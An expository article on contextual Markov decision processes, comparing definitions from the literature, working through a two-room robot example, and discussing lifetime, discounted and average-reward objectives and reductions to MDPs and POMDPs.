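# Contextual Markov decision processes: a formal model of agents that face a sequence of tasks

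## What is a contextual Markov decision process?

A contextual Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that faces a series of related tasks. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It extends the ordinary Markov decision process, which describes a single task, to a family of tasks that share the same possible situations and actions. Each task has a context, a variable that determines what the actions lead to and how much reward they earn. The context might be a patient's laboratory results in medical treatment, or the friction of the floor for a walking robot.

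*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) proposed the model under this name, and papers from 2026 still start from its definition. The model builds on the ordinary Markov decision process.

### Markov decision processes

Operations researchers developed the Markov decision process (MDP) in the 1950s to study decisions with uncertain outcomes. At each time step, the agent sees the current state s, one of a set S, and picks an action a from a set A. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and gives the agent a reward R(s, a), which is a single number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case, it assigns one action to each state.

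"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. In one of its examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office. The robot's state must include its battery charge, because a search that is safe on a high charge can leave it stranded on a low one.

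The same chapter sets out the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Anyone who models a problem as an MDP makes this substantial assumption. The chapter defends it on practical grounds, because reward signals have worked in many applications, though the framework may not suit every decision problem.

The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of course notes, shows how to compute it using a machine with wash, paint and eject buttons. Ejecting a painted object gives a reward of 10, ejecting any other object gives 0, and washing or painting gives −3. Painting a clean object succeeds with probability 0.8. If the machine holds a clean object and one press is left, the best choice is to eject it for 0, since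 painting would give −3 and leave no press for ejecting. With two presses left, painting and then ejecting has an expected reward of −3 + 0.8 × 10 = 5. The best action therefore depends on how many steps remain.

This calculation starts from the last press and works backwards. The Bellman equation is the general form of the procedure. Write V_h(s) for the value of state s under the best policy when h steps remain. With no steps left the value is 0, and otherwise

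V_h(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + gamma × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{h−1}(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The agent takes the action for which the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state is largest.

Gamma is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. When the number of steps is fixed, people usually set gamma to 1, as in the calculation for the machine. When the process has no known end, a gamma below 1 keeps the total reward finite. In the MIT notes' interpretation, a gamma of 0.9 means that the process stops with probability 0.1 at every step, so the agent can expect 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps.

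### The definition of 2015

Hallak and colleagues defined a contextual MDP as the tuple (C, S, A, M(c)). C is the set of contexts, S the set of states and A the set of actions. M is a function that maps each context c to an ordinary MDP with its own transition probabilities P_c, rewards R_c and distribution of starting states. Only S and A have to be the same for all contexts.

The motivating example was a large website with unknown visitors. The site chooses which articles and advertisements to show, the visitor moves from page to page, and the reward could be the time the visitor spends there. How people respond depends on their age, gender, income and location. Cookies can help the site recognize a returning visitor, but they don't help on a first visit or when a child uses a parent's tablet. The site therefore deals with a visitor whose type is unknown, stays the same for the whole visit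 and affects every click.

A single MDP fits this situation badly because its transition probabilities would average over people who behave differently. The resulting policy would suit an average visitor who may not exist. Using one MDP per type of visitor avoids this averaging, but the site then has to learn several MDPs and work out which one applies to the current visitor. Hallak and colleagues gave a first algorithm for doing both, which sorts past visits into clusters.

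Their definition puts no condition on M, so two contexts that look almost alike may have entirely different MDPs, and experience with one may not help with the other. An agent that can see which of a few contexts it is in could learn a separate model for each. Sharing experience between contexts can reduce the data it needs only under an added assumption. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017) considered medical treatment, where a model of a single patient has too little data and a model of all patients together has mostly irrelevant data. They assumed that the closer two contexts are, the less their transition probabilities and rewards can differ, so that similar patients respond similarly.

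### A task distribution and a discount factor

The four-part tuple leaves open which tasks the agent will meet and how much a late reward counts. On the choice of tasks Hallak and colleagues were deliberately permissive, and let the environment pick each context "in a random, adversarial or any other fashion". A fuller version of the model settles both matters, and writes out what M contains:

(S, A, C, D, P_c, R_c, gamma).

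D is the task distribution, the probability distribution from which contexts come. The agent faces K tasks of H steps each, T = KH steps in all. For every task the environment draws a context c from D and puts the agent in a starting state. The agent then acts for H steps under the transition probabilities P_c and the rewards R_c, and the next draw follows. On a single task, a policy's score is the average, over contexts drawn from D, of the expected discounted sum

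R_c(s_0, a_0) + gamma × R_c(s_1, a_1) + … + gamma^(H−1) × R_c(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}).

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a context as a setting of the parameters and a task as the environment that this setting produces.

All tasks share S and A, so one policy can act in all of them. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, point out that states and actions could in principle vary with the context too, but they adopt the usual restriction that both stay fixed. This limits a formal model very little, since a modeller who needs an extra room in one task can add it to S and make it unreachable in the others. It limits a physical agent more, because the agent needs the same sensors and controls in every task.

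The context also stays fixed within a task. This is clearly true of a visitor's age. Floor friction stays fixed only until the robot moves from tiles to carpet, and a modeller who cares about that change should put friction in the state, which can vary within a task. Because the context is fixed, evidence about it from the first step is still valid at the last step.

The task distribution D is probably the least realistic part of the model. Because tasks are drawn from it independently, the next task doesn't depend on the previous one or on how well the agent did. Amani, Yang and Cheng (2022), in *Provably Efficient Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give the example of a household robot that is sent for a glass of water and breaks the glass, so its next task is likely to be cleaning up. They therefore drop D and let an adversary choose each task after watching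 the agent.

### A robot and two rooms

Suppose that a robot starts every task in a hall between two rooms. The states in S are the hall, the left room and the right room, and the actions in A are "go left" and "go right". If the robot goes left in the left room or right in the right room, it hits a wall and stays where it is. Each task lasts H = 5 steps. The context is "left" or "right", each with probability one half under D, and it determines which room gives a reward. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every step on which it enters that room or stays in it. Going back to the hall takes one step and gives no reward. Gamma is 1 for now.

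If somebody tells the robot the context, it walks straight into the room that gives the reward and receives a reward of 1 on each of the five steps. The robot is following a context-aware policy, which means its actions depend on both the state and the context.

A robot that is not told which room gives the reward can try the left room first. If that room gives the reward, the robot stays and earns 5 in total. If it earns nothing, it knows that the right room gives the reward, so it returns to the hall on the second step and earns 1 on each of the remaining three. Its average total is (5 + 3)/2 = 4. The Bellman equation gives the same total of 3 when the first guess is wrong. When the right room gives the reward and h steps remain, the right room and the hall are each worth h and the left room is worth h − 1. After the wrong first move, the robot is in the left room with four steps left,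 so it can still earn 4 − 1 = 3.

The third robot always goes left and earns either 5 or 0, an average of 2.5. Its policy is context-blind, meaning that it chooses actions from the current state alone. No other context-blind policy does better on average, because the position of a robot following such a policy is independent of the context. Any room the robot occupies gives a reward with probability one half, so it can earn at most 2.5 on average over five steps.

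| Behaviour | Left room pays | Right room pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the context | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Guess and correct | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Always go left | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The robot that guesses and corrects starts with no more information than the robot that always goes left, but it earns 1.5 more because it remembers whether the first room had the reward. If gamma is 0.9 instead of 1, the averages fall to about 4.10 for the informed robot, 3.15 for the guessing robot and 2.05 for the robot that always goes left. The guessing robot then earns 23 per cent less than the informed one, compared with 20 per cent less before, because a wrong guess wastes the earliest steps, which now have the most weight. These figures apply only if the robot knows the building and knows that exactly one room has a reward. A robot that also had to discover this would earn less in its first tasks.

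### How versions of the model differ

In the two-room building, the context changes the rewards but not the transition probabilities. Amani and colleagues make the same choice. This makes learning easier, because whatever the robot learns about moving around the house during one task remains true in the next, and only the rewards differ.

Hallak and colleagues' definition lets everything except S and A vary, but their analysis holds the rewards and starting states constant, so only the transition probabilities depend on the context. The robot can infer the context from its rewards, but an agent in this setting has to infer it from how the states follow one another. The building would fit this case if the reward were always in the same room and the context determined which of two doors to that room was locked. Modi and colleagues let both transitions and rewards vary, which seems natural for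 patients.

Definitions also differ in what the tuple contains. Wen and colleagues list nine parts, including the context distribution, the discount factor, the horizon H and the distribution of starting states. Sahraei Ardakani and Song (2026), in *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, keep the four parts of the 2015 definition and introduce the context distribution and the discount factor only when they state the objective. This is partly bookkeeping, but keeping the distribution separate can make sense. Their method trains an agent on easy contexts first and gradually shifts towards the target contexts, so the distribution changes during training while the family of tasks stays the same. Chapman and colleagues leave the distribution out for a similar reason, because they train in a single context and test in others. *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual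 MDPs* (2026) also uses a four-part tuple, with a separate assumption that contexts come from a fixed distribution unknown to the agent.

The tuple also does not specify whether the agent sees the context. *MATE* (2026), which concerns agents with memory, defines a contextual MDP as a set of MDPs with an unobserved context. Modi and colleagues used almost the same tuple as Hallak and colleagues but made the context visible from the start of every task.

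| Work | Parts of the tuple, in its own letters | What the context changes | Does the agent see it? | How contexts arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallak and colleagues | C, S, A, M(c) | Transitions only, in the analysis | No | In any fashion |
| Modi and colleagues | C, S, A, M | Transitions and rewards | Yes | In any order |
| Amani and colleagues | S, A, W, H, P, r (W is the set of contexts) | Rewards only | Yes | In any order, even an adversary's |
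| Chapman and colleagues | C, S, A, M′, gamma | Transitions and rewards | Yes | From different distributions in training and testing |
| *MATE* | A set of triples S, A, P_c | Transitions and rewards | No | From a prior distribution |
| Wen and colleagues | S, C, A, R, P, p_0, rho, gamma, H | Transitions, rewards and starting state | Yes | From the distribution rho |

Two theorems about "contextual MDPs" may therefore concern quite different problems, and readers often can't tell this from the tuple alone. The notation can also confuse readers. In the 2015 paper, K is the number of contexts, H is the number of episodes, and T is the length of one episode.

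### Other models with similar names

Many papers shorten "contextual MDP" to CMDP. The same abbreviation also stands for "constrained MDP", a different model in which the agent has to keep certain costs within limits while it collects reward.

A more confusing overlap dates from 2016, when Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) used "Contextual-MDP" for a model without any family of tasks, in *Contextual-MDPs for PAC-Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*. Their agent moves through a small number of hidden states and receives a rich observation, such as a camera image, at each step. The defining condition is that the best action depends only on the current observation. Later that year, the same three researchers and others proposed a more general model, the "contextual decision process", in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy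 and colleagues, 2016). There too, the context is the information the agent can use to choose an action at a given step. In an Atari game, it could be the last four frames. They note that for Hallak and colleagues, the context is instead static information about the whole task.

Both groups took the word "context" from contextual bandits, a simpler problem in which a learner sees some information, makes one choice, receives a reward and starts again. Each round of a bandit problem lasts one step, so information about the round is also information about the step. When a task has several steps, information about the task is distinct from information about a single step. Hallak and colleagues used "context" for the first kind, while the other group used it for the second.

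A recent model is closer to the original and easier to mistake for it. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs*, study contexts that affect both transitions and rewards, as in the 2015 definition, but the environment draws a new context at every step and shows it to the agent before the agent acts. In Tetris, their standard example, the board is the state and the incoming piece is the context. In the two-room building, a coin toss before each step would decide which room gives the reward on that step. A robot that saw every toss could still collect a total reward of only about 3.56 on average over five steps, compared with 5 when the context stays fixed, because it would often be in the wrong room when the result of the toss changed.

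## What does it mean to maximise reward over a lifetime of tasks?

An agent can learn an excellent policy over 100 tasks and still collect little reward because it learned slowly. Whether it has done well depends on what its designers wanted to maximise. Papers on sequences of tasks use at least three different quantities, often under the same name.

### Three objectives

The simplest is the score from the previous section, the expected return of a fixed policy π on one random task:

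J(π) = E[ Σ_{h=0}^{H−1} gamma^h × r_h ].

Here r_h is the reward on step h, and the expectation E covers both the draw of the context from D and the chance events during the task. The survey *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes this as one version of multi-task learning, in which a single policy has to do well on average over all tasks. The policy may remember what happened earlier in the same task, as the guessing robot does, but it remembers nothing from previous tasks. We call J the random-task return.

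The second quantity is the lifetime reward of a learning algorithm A over K tasks:

L(A) = E[ Σ_{k=1}^{K} Σ_{h=0}^{H−1} gamma^h × r_{k,h} ],

where r_{k,h} is the reward on step h of task k. Discounting restarts with every task, and if gamma is 1 the formula is a plain sum. McGill University's *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture, uses the plain sum, taken from the agent's first observation to its last.

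The third quantity treats the whole sequence as one long life and discounts it from the first step:

L_gamma(A) = E[ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} gamma^t × r_t ].

The counter t runs on from one task to the next. This is the discounted lifetime reward.

J measures the performance of a policy, while L and L_gamma measure that of a learning algorithm. A policy determines what the agent does within a task, and the learning algorithm chooses the next policy based on everything that has happened so far. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) defines such an algorithm as a sequence of functions, one per episode, each mapping the history so far to a probability distribution over policies. An agent that learns uses different policies in different tasks, so its total reward measures the performance of the whole algorithm.

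A finished policy is an algorithm that doesn't use its history. If Gamma = gamma^H is the discount over one whole task, a finished policy has a lifetime reward of K × J(π) and a discounted lifetime reward of J(π) × (1 − Gamma^K)/(1 − Gamma). Both are fixed multiples of J(π), so all three objectives rank finished policies in the same order. The rankings can differ only when they include agents that change from one task to the next.

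### What the discount factor does

In the two-room building, a gamma of 0.99 has little effect within a task, since the fifth and last step still has a weight of 0.99^4, or about 0.96. If discounting continues across the whole lifetime, a reward 400 steps away, which is 80 tasks later, has a weight of only 0.99^400, or about 0.018.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures this with an effective horizon, the number of initial steps that hold half of the total weight. For a constant gamma, it is ln 2 / ln(1/gamma), which is 69 steps at 0.99, or about 14 tasks in the building. Hutter objects that, for any constant gamma, some problem needs a longer horizon. For example, a horizon of five moves is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

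A modeller can also use one discount factor within tasks and another between them. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, did something similar when they trained a language model on puzzles and simulated web shopping. The model had up to three attempts at each task and wrote a reflection after each failed one. The training objective was

E[ Σ_{n=0}^{N−1} delta^n × Σ_{h=0}^{H−1} gamma^h × r_{n,h} ],

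where n numbers the attempts and delta is the discount from one attempt to the next. If delta is 1, every attempt counts equally. If delta is gamma^H, the attempts form one continuous life, and if delta is 0, only the first attempt counts. With their default of 0.6, a success on the third attempt has 0.36 times the weight of a success on the first. That value gave the best final results on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and in the web shop, while MineSweeper did better with 0.9. These were repeated attempts at the same task, so the experiment concerns learning within one context.

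*MAGE* (2026) keeps the two discount factors but changes the reward. The reward for each episode becomes its improvement over the previous one, R_n − R_{n−1}, except that the first episode keeps its full reward. Without discounting, these terms sum to the last episode's reward, so rewarding progress can turn a lifetime objective into one about the final result.

### When a loss now pays for itself later

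Suppose that an agent can give up x in the current task and gain g in every later task, with both amounts discounted to the start of their own task. If gamma runs through the whole life, the next task has weight Gamma, the one after it Gamma², and so on. Over an endless life the gains add up to

g × (Gamma + Gamma² + Gamma³ + …) = g × Gamma/(1 − Gamma).

The sacrifice is worthwhile if this exceeds x. With gamma = 0.99 and five steps per task, Gamma is about 0.951 and Gamma/(1 − Gamma) is about 19.4, so the agent should accept a loss of up to about 19.4 times the gain per task.

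If discounting restarts with each of 100 equally valued tasks, the factor equals the number of tasks remaining, so it falls from 99 in the first task to 0 in the last. In an endless discounted lifetime, the factor is 19.4 in every task. If only the current task counts, the factor is 0 and no sacrifice for later tasks is worthwhile.

Suppose a sign in the building's hall names the room that gives the reward, but the robot can't read. Learning to read takes one whole task, in which the robot earns nothing. At gamma = 0.99, guessing and correcting is worth 3.91 per task and knowing the room is worth 4.90. The robot therefore gives up x = 3.91 to gain g = 0.995 in each later task. Those gains are worth about 19.3 in total, so it should learn to read. At gamma = 0.9 the factor is only 1.44, and the robot would give up 3.15 for later gains worth 1.37, so it should not learn. The break-even point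 is a gamma of about 0.953. People often choose gamma for convenience in training, but here a small change in it determines whether the best agent learns to read.

### Exploration as a decision problem

An agent rarely knows x and g in advance. In *A Meta-MDP Approach to Exploration for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Garcia and Thomas (2019) proposed learning from earlier tasks how best to explore a new one, and showed that this problem is itself a Markov decision process. In their method, an ordinary agent learns each task from scratch with a standard algorithm, while an "advisor" keeps its knowledge from task to task. The advisor chooses the action whenever the agent explores, which happens with a set probability in each episode.

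For the advisor, the environment includes the agent. The state of this larger process, the meta-MDP, consists of the state within the task, the number of the current episode, the task itself and the contents of the agent's memory. The actions and rewards are those of the task, and the rewards are not discounted. After each step, the task state changes according to the task's transition probabilities, and the agent's memory changes according to its learning algorithm. When the last episode on a task ends, the environment draws a new task and the memory returns to its initial contents. Garcia and Thomas proved that an optimal policy for the meta-MDP is an exploration policy that maximises expected total reward on a random task.

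Their "lifetime" is all the episodes that the agent spends on one task, so it is shorter than the lifetime in L(A). Even so, the construction shows that a learning agent's total reward over all its episodes becomes the return of a fixed policy once the state includes the learner's memory, which makes the state very large. The theorem also lets the advisor see the task and the agent's memory, whereas the training procedure updates the advisor from ordinary states, actions and rewards.

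In a pole-balancing problem, the agent's mean total reward per lifetime rose from 25,283 in the first 50 rounds of the advisor's training to 30,552 in the last 50. In another problem, a creature moved by firing any combination of eight thrusters, and the advisor learned to avoid combinations that cancel out. These combinations are useless in every task, so they are worth remembering. The advisor's policy performed the tasks themselves poorly, and policies trained for each task did much better.

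A driving experiment illustrates the investment calculation. Garcia and Thomas adapted a steering policy to eight simulated cars, one after another, and counted the training episodes until each car kept its lane for 1,000 steps. On the first four cars, this took an average of 42 episodes with the untrained advisor and 12 with random exploration. On the last four, it took an average of 5 with the advisor and 18 with random exploration. Garcia and Thomas correctly present this as a benefit that appears once the advisor has had training. Over all eight cars, however, training took 188 episodes with the advisor and 120 with random exploration. At a saving of 13 episodes per car, the advisor would have needed six more cars to bring its total below that of random exploration.

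### Average reward

In research on continual learning, which studies agents that keep learning for as long as they run, discounted reward has had more attention, but some researchers argue for average reward instead. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose to maximise the long-run average reward per step,

r̄(A) = lim inf_{T→∞} E[ (1/T) × Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} r_t ],

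under a limit on the computation per step. The "lim inf" covers averages that never settle, and takes the lowest level to which they keep returning.

They mainly argue that a long-lived agent can build skills on top of earlier skills, but has no reason to do so if its objective gives late rewards almost no weight. Average reward also determines what an agent should remember. Forgetting a task that never returns does not lower the agent's average reward, and forgetting one that does return lowers it only slightly if the agent relearns the task quickly. Researchers, however, often test continual learners on old tasks and count every loss of skill as a failure.

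The weakness of average reward is that early performance doesn't affect it. As Kumar and colleagues point out, an agent that chooses badly for its first 10,000 steps has the same average reward as one that doesn't, because any finite stretch has no effect on the limit. They reply that this matters less in a changing world, where an agent that learns slowly loses reward after every change. In their example, the agent tosses one of two coins at each step, and someone occasionally replaces a coin with a new one of unknown bias. This reply is weaker for a contextual MDP with a fixed D, where an agent can learn the family of tasks once. If the agent then settles on a policy π, its average reward (with gamma = 1) is J(π)/H, so average reward ranks agents by their final policies, just as the random-task return does.

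The illiterate robot example shows how far the rankings can differ. One robot always guesses and corrects. Two others earn nothing while they learn to read the sign, which takes one of them 10 tasks and the other 30. The table gives their scores, with gamma = 0.99 for the discounted lifetime reward and no discounting for the other scores.

| Robot | Final policy on a random task | Lifetime reward, 100 tasks | Discounted lifetime reward, 100 tasks | Long-run average per step |
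|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses and corrects | 4 | 400 | 79.2 | 0.8 |
| Reads after 10 tasks | 5 | 450 | 59.8 | 1 |
| Reads after 30 tasks | 5 | 350 | 21.5 | 1 |

The final policy is the right measure if the designers train the robot in a simulator and then sell it with its policy frozen, since the 30 lost tasks don't affect customers. If the robot learns on the job and the job has 100 tasks, lifetime reward is the better measure, and the slow learner comes last. The discounted score makes sense if the job has a 0.01 probability of ending at each step, because it may end before the robot can use what it has learned. Average reward suits a robot that will work for so long that the difference between 10 and 30 lost tasks is negligible.

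Jiang and colleagues found such a reversal in trained agents, where the better method depended on whether the user allowed more than one attempt. On MineSweeper, their method solved 44.1 per cent of boards on the first attempt, against 52.0 per cent for the best conventionally trained model, but 74.4 per cent within three attempts, against 55.1. In the web shop, their method scored 67.8 per cent on the first attempt, against 73.4, and 89.1 per cent within three, against 75.2.

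Discounted and average reward are more closely related than the table suggests. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) proves that if a process restarts with probability 1 − gamma at every step, its average reward is (1 − gamma) times the discounted return of the original process. For a finite MDP, any policy that is optimal for a gamma close enough to 1 also has the highest average reward, as *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) notes. Under a stricter criterion, Blackwell optimality, a policy must be best for every gamma above some level. In an endless version of the example, the robot that reads after 10 tasks has the highest discounted return of the three once gamma exceeds about 0.996, so this criterion distinguishes between the two robots that read, while average reward doesn't. In practice, raising gamma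 slows convergence and may make learning unstable, as *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes.

Hutter gives a reason to keep some preference for early reward. Suppose an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward is (k − 1)/k at step k. An agent with a known lifetime should wait until the last step, but one that lives forever should always wait a little longer, so it never collects anything. Hutter summarises this as "Immortal agents are lazy". He proposes a discount that weakens with age instead. If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the effective horizon at step k is k steps, so the agent always looks about as far ahead as it has already lived.

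Average reward also needs an assumption about recovery. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that people who use average reward usually assume a form of ergodicity, under which the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent began. Hutter objects that this doesn't hold in the real world, where an agent that loses an arm doesn't get it back. A contextual MDP avoids this difficulty because each task begins in a fresh state and only the agent's knowledge carries over.

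### Agents that never stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) leaves open the choice between average and discounted reward, and defines the problem by how the best agents behave. The definition starts from a set of simple behaviours called the basis, which for a neural network could be all possible settings of its weights. A learning rule picks one member of the basis after each new experience. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it acts exactly like one fixed member of the basis whatever happens next. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

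Abel and colleagues give an example that is close to a contextual MDP with a hidden context. An agent moves through a grid whose walls and rewards come from one of ten MDPs, and at each step the active MDP switches to another with probability 0.001. The agent sees its position but not which MDP is active. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. One version kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, while the other gradually reduced its rate to zero. The constant-rate version earned more reward, as one would expect when any fixed set of estimates soon goes out of date.

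Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the basis, as Abel and colleagues prove and discuss. In the two-room building with no sign, if the basis contains only context-blind policies, the best robot keeps switching between "go left" and "go right" for ever, and the problem is continual. If the basis also contains rules with a memory of the current task, one of those rules is to guess and correct. The best robot can adopt that rule and stop switching, so the problem is not continual, although the robot behaves the same way in both cases. Abel and colleagues argue that the basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit what an agent can represent. Kumar and colleagues illustrate such a limit with an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons. A large network learns both patterns and can then stop learning, while a network too small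 to hold both has to relearn one of them every season.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, go further and doubt that expected total reward is the right measure. Estimating an expectation requires repeated trials from the same start, and an agent with one life never returns to its start. They would instead measure how much more reward the agent could have expected, from each moment it reached, with a different fixed policy. Every moment has equal weight. They concede that this measure can't rank two agents in general, since each agent reaches different situations. It can show that an agent adapts well to its own circumstances, but a designer choosing between two agents still needs one of the totals.

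Measuring such a total fairly is difficult too. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often tune an agent's settings over complete lifetimes, which gives it information that an agent with only one life could not have. They list ten desirable properties of a continual learner, including the ability to weigh delays and risks against each other, and know of no published evaluation in which one agent has all ten. The first is learning through a single life without resets or announced task boundaries. The contextual MDP used here does not meet that condition, because every task returns the agent to a starting state.

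## Why not treat the context as part of the state?

A modeller can always put the context into the state. If the agent sees the context, this gives an ordinary MDP, and all the standard theory applies. If the context is latent (the agent has to infer it), this gives a partially observable MDP, an older model in which the agent sees only part of the state. As long as contexts come from a distribution D, these two models can therefore describe everything a contextual MDP can, so the reason to use one can't be that it describes more problems.

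### A visible context

The states of the new MDP are pairs (s, c). Its transition probabilities are

P((s′, c′) | (s, c), a) = P_c(s′ | s, a) if c′ = c, and 0 otherwise,

and its reward is R_c(s, a). At the start of a task, the environment draws c from D and then draws a starting state for that context. A policy in this MDP chooses its action from the pair (s, c), so it is simply a context-aware policy. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) defines contextual MDPs this way from the outset, as MDPs in which one component of the state stays fixed until the episode ends.

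The two-room building has three states and two contexts, so the new MDP has six states:

| State (place, room that pays) | "Go left" leads to | Reward | "Go right" leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (hall, left) | (left room, left) | 1 | (right room, left) | 0 |
| (left room, left) | (left room, left) | 1 | (hall, left) | 0 |
| (right room, left) | (hall, left) | 0 | (right room, left) | 0 |
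| (hall, right) | (left room, right) | 0 | (right room, right) | 1 |
| (left room, right) | (left room, right) | 0 | (hall, right) | 0 |
| (right room, right) | (hall, right) | 0 | (right room, right) | 1 |

Each task starts in (hall, left) or (hall, right) with equal probability, and the best policy earns 5 from either. No action moves the agent between the first three rows and the last three.

### A latent context

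In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation at each step instead of the state, and chooses its actions based on the history of observations and actions. In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) write out the reduction to a POMDP. The states are again pairs (s, c) in which c never changes, and the agent observes only s. In one of their examples, a robot without weather sensors moves around a city where the day's weather affects the pavement.

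In the two-room building, the observation must also include the last reward, because the robot has no other evidence about which room pays. The robot can summarise its evidence in a belief b(c), the probability that it assigns to each context. After a step from s to s′, Bayes' rule gives

b′(c) ∝ b(c) × P_c(s′ | s, a) × (probability of the observed reward in context c).

In a general POMDP, the agent also has to allow for changes in the hidden part of the state since the last observation. A constant context makes that step unnecessary.

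The pair of visible state and belief is itself the state of an ordinary MDP. In the building, the first move always reveals the context, so this MDP has only seven states, namely the six in the table and the hall with a belief of one half. If the robot goes left from there, its expected total is

½ × (1 + 4) + ½ × (0 + 3) = 4,

which is what the robot that guesses and corrects earned. Noisy evidence produces many more beliefs. If the paying room gave its reward only half the time, a robot that waited in the left room and received nothing would lower its belief in "left" from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9.

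Hallak and colleagues accepted that POMDPs cover their model, but called them too general and suggested that a constant context might allow a simpler solution. In the worst case, a constant context doesn't make the problem easier. Finding the best policy for a known MDP with a fixed number of steps takes polynomial time. For a known POMDP, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that it is also PSPACE-complete for a set of MDPs with a fixed hidden index, when the agent is scored by its expected reward in the worst MDP. Chen and colleagues report that maximising the average over a known distribution is PSPACE-hard too.

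Bovy and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to picking a model at random and hiding the choice. If the models are MDPs, the result is generally a POMDP, which is a harder kind of problem. If they are POMDPs with no randomness in their transitions and observations, the result is another POMDP of the same kind. Bovy and colleagues prove that planning for several such models remains NP-complete, as it is for one. The two-room building belongs to this easier class.

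They also point out that a set of environments without a distribution is not a POMDP, since a POMDP needs probabilities for its starting states. Hallak and colleagues deliberately assumed no distribution over contexts, so reducing their original model to a POMDP requires assuming one.

### The cost of learning each context separately

Hallak and colleagues objected to merging context and state mainly because it creates "distinct unconnected dynamic chains", as in the two halves of the table. They preferred a separate transition table for each context, which is more compact. The merged MDP's table has (|S||C|)² × |A| entries, while the separate tables have |C| × |S|² × |A| in total. For the building, the merged table has 72 entries and the separate tables have 36. With 1,000 contexts, the merged table would be 1,000 times as large as the separate tables combined, and at least 99.9 per cent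 of its entries would be zero.

This saves storage but no experience, because the agent still has to learn every separate table. Suppose that context c comes up in K_c of the K tasks, and that the agent runs a fresh copy of a standard learning algorithm for each context. Regret is the reward that the agent loses compared with one that follows the best policy from the start. For a single MDP, a good algorithm keeps regret over n tasks below B√n, where B = √(H³|S||A|), up to constants and logarithms. Over all contexts, the bound becomes

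Σ_c B√K_c ≤ B√(|C|K),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when every context comes up equally often.

Merging the context into the state gives the same regret bound as learning each context separately. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, apply a standard algorithm to the MDP on state-context pairs and obtain a bound of order √(H³|S||A||C|K), which is again B√(|C|K). *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* describes the regret of separate learning as linear in the number of contexts. The two descriptions agree if each context comes up a fixed number of times m, because then K = m|C| and the bound is B|C|√m.

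With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can't lose more than H per task, so the bound is informative only once B√(|C|K) is less than HK. This requires more than H|S||A||C| tasks, if we ignore constants and logarithms. In the building, that threshold is 30 tasks per context, or 60 in all. In a similar building with 1,000 contexts, it would be 30,000 tasks.

An agent that learns each context separately does worst on its early tasks, because most of their contexts are new to it. If 1,000 contexts are equally likely, the next context after 100 tasks is still new with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.90. The agent starts about 95 of the first 100 tasks with no relevant knowledge. If the context is a continuous quantity, such as the weight of a load, it may never repeat exactly, in which case the agent never improves from one task to the next.

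### What the separation makes possible

Hallak and colleagues also argued that merging context and state reduces the model's power to generalise. Taken literally, this is wrong, because their definition assumes no similarity between the MDPs of different contexts. Any assumption about contexts can also be stated as an assumption about the merged MDP. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that a contextual MDP is trivially a factored MDP, one whose state has separate components, in this case the original state and the context.

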